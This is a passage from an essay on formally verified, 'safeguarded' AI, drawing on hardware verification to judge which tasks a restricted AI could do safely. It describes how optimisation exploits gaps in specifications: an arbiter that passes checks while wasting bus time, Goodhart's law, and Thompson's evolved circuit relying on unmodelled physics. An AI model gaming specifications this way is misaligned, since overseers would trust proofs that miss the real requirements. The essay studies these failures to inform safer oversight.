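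One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the proposal needs, since building a synthesizer that can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. This seems right, because comparing a requested sequence with a fixed list is a finite, digital task, and engineers could probably verify a circuit that does it. But somebody has to write the list, and it can't include a pathogen that nobody has thought of. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, also replied, agreeing with most of Dickson's specific comments. But he expects the balance to change as adversaries become more powerful and AI systems become better at mathematics.

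David Dalrymple had meanwhile started a programme on these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency cancelled plans to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for the project went to mathematical tools instead. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper" has become less likely.

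The programme will concentrate first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall as a demonstration, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page mentions microelectronics as another likely starting point. These are digital systems with exact models, so the programme has moved towards the kind of task where chip makers succeeded. Ammann still lists power grids, supply chains and clinical trials among the hoped-for uses.

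### Five tasks for a restricted AI

The features from the chip industry can now serve as a checklist for particular tasks. The entries are again judgements, not measurements.

| | Circuit optimisation | Faster code with a reference version | Proving stated theorems | Protein design | City transit plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | Yes, blocks and registers | Often, functions | Yes, lemmas | Few, as one change can alter the whole shape | Few, as each line affects traffic on others |
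| Automatic check of every case | Usually, though multipliers are hard | Sometimes, but loops and memory cause trouble | Yes, a proof checker | No, it takes a laboratory | Only for rules such as safe distances |
| Exact specification exists | Yes, the old circuit | Yes, the old program | Yes, the theorem | Only for parts of the goal | No |
| Reuse | Yes, in later versions | Yes, while the function stays the same | Yes, in a shared library | Some, if the target stays the same | Little, as cities differ |
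| Same statement works in tests | Yes | Yes | Partly, by looking for counterexamples | Partly, as a laboratory measures something else | Partly, with invented passengers |
| Repair after release | Very hard | Usually a patch | Withdraw the theorem | Hard once a patient has taken it | Easy for timetables, hard for tunnels |
| Knowledge of people needed | None | Usually none | None for the proof | Of bodies, not minds | A lot |

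Circuit optimisation has nearly every advantage, which is no surprise, because the list came from circuits.

When a restricted AI is asked to speed up existing code, the original code serves as a ready-made specification, but checking the new code against it is less automated than in hardware. This is why Google still has a programmer review AlphaEvolve's faster encryption code. Matching the original's outputs may not be enough either, since the engineer may also need a timing requirement to keep a key secret.

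Checking is even better in theorem proving than in hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, and people can trust it without understanding the proof. The risk is that a definition is wrong. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, but accidentally defines "prime" so that 1 counts. The AI can then prove the statement in one step, since 1 divides everything. People also have to choose which theorems are worth proving, because a proof engine with no knowledge of people can't do that for them.

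Protein design shows that a task can have a finite search space and still lack a formal specification. A protein of 100 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, has $20^{100}$ possible sequences, about $10^{130}$, which is fewer than the $10^{140}$ arrangements of NVIDIA's 32-bit adder. But a program can check exactly whether an adder is correct, while a protein's behaviour in a cell depends on physics and biology that no exact model covers. Designers can score candidates with a program that predicts a protein's shape, then test the best ones in a laboratory. The prediction narrows the search, but it isn't a specification. A restricted AI could be useful for this work, as long as people don't treat a high score as proof that a protein will work.

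For the transit plan, engineers can formalise some requirements, such as the budget and the minimum distance between trains. The main goal is harder to formalise. Suppose 900 residents live near the centre and travel for 20 minutes, while 100 live on the outskirts and travel for 60. The average is 24 minutes. If the specification asks for the shortest average journey among passengers, the AI can cut the average to 20 minutes by closing the outer stations, because the residents who used them are no longer passengers. If the city adds a rule that every district must have a service, the AI may schedule only one train a day. Each new rule requires another decision about what residents are owed, which is more a political question than an engineering one.

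So a restricted AI could do three of these tasks with most of the advantages that chip makers had. It could propose candidates for the fourth. For the transit plan, it could at best solve subproblems that people had already specified, such as a timetable for fixed demand.

### Searching for anything that passes

Even for the easier tasks, experience with hardware may overstate how well specifications would work for a restricted AI. Engineers wrote most of their properties to catch human mistakes, such as when a designer trying to build a working arbiter gets a condition wrong. An AI that searches for the smallest circuit satisfying a set of properties can return one that doesn't work as an arbiter, if that circuit is simpler and also passes.

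For instance, mutual exclusion alone allows an arbiter that never grants the bus to either processor. Suppose the engineer adds that a processor that keeps requesting must get the bus within two ticks. The earlier design satisfies this with three registers, but a single register $t$ is enough:

$$t' = \neg t, \qquad g_A = t, \qquad g_B = \neg t.$$

This circuit ignores the requests and gives the bus to A and B in turn. It satisfies both properties for runs of any length, but it wastes half of the bus time whenever only one processor needs the bus. Neither property forbids this waste. A human designer would be unlikely to submit such a circuit, so the missing property might never have mattered with a human designer.

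A small calculation shows why the same specification can be adequate for one source of designs and poor for another. Let $r$ be the share of proposed designs that are right, let $f$ be the share of wrong designs that pass, and suppose all the right ones pass. The share of right designs among those that pass is

$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)f}.$$

| | Share right before checking | Share of wrong designs that pass | Share right after checking |
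|---|---|---|---|
| Careful designer | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Blind search | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Blind search, complete specification | 1 in 1,000,000 | None | 100% |

The numbers are invented, and a modern AI doesn't search blindly. If it has learned from good designs, it may propose mostly good ones. But if wrong designs are smaller or faster, optimisation will push it towards them. Only equivalence checking, in the last row, is safe regardless of where the designs come from, which is why it suits AI so well.

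Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same danger as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable under strong optimisation. Hardware already provides two small examples, the NVIDIA adders that did well only on a simple formula and the vacuous assertions that Zheng and colleagues warned about in 2026.

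ARIA argues that a trusted proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. ARIA is right about the proof, but the alternating arbiter can pass the checker without cheating, because it has a valid proof that it meets an inadequate specification. Ammann accepts this point, writing that as machines do more of the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people must understand and audit carefully.

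Removing human models does not stop an AI from exploiting such gaps, because finding the alternating arbiter takes no knowledge of people. But it should make the gaps easier to notice. The search did not select for circuits that look correct, and an engineer who reads the three equations will see at once that the requests are missing. A circuit with a million gates would be much harder to read.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

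Harrison describes verification as a chain of four stages: the actual requirements, a mathematical specification, a mathematical model of the design, and the actual system. A proof connects only the specification and the model. The arbiter exploits the gap between the requirements and the specification. A search can also exploit the gap between the model and the physical device.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to configure a 100-cell corner of an FPGA to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one. Thompson gave the circuit no clock. The search program tested each candidate on the real chip, kept the better ones, and combined and mutated them. After a few thousand generations, it produced a circuit that could tell the tones apart using far fewer cells than an engineer would have expected to need.

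Some cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed their values. They apparently influenced the other cells through some physical effect that the digital description of the chip leaves out. The circuit also worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip, even though the digital description was identical there. In effect, the specification had required only that the circuit work in its original place on that chip, and the search found a circuit that did.

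Ordinary chip design prevents this by limiting what a designer may build. Registers change only at clock ticks, gates come from a tested library, and a timing check leaves a margin for heat and variation between chips. Within these limits, the digital model is accurate enough for a proof to carry over to the manufactured chip. An AI that rewrites RTL, as AlphaEvolve did, stays within them. An AI that could place transistors freely and was scored on a few test chips might produce circuits that no digital proof applies to.

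The protection isn't perfect even for conventional designs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The digital model was accurate enough for ordinary use, but the attackers looked for cases where it fails.
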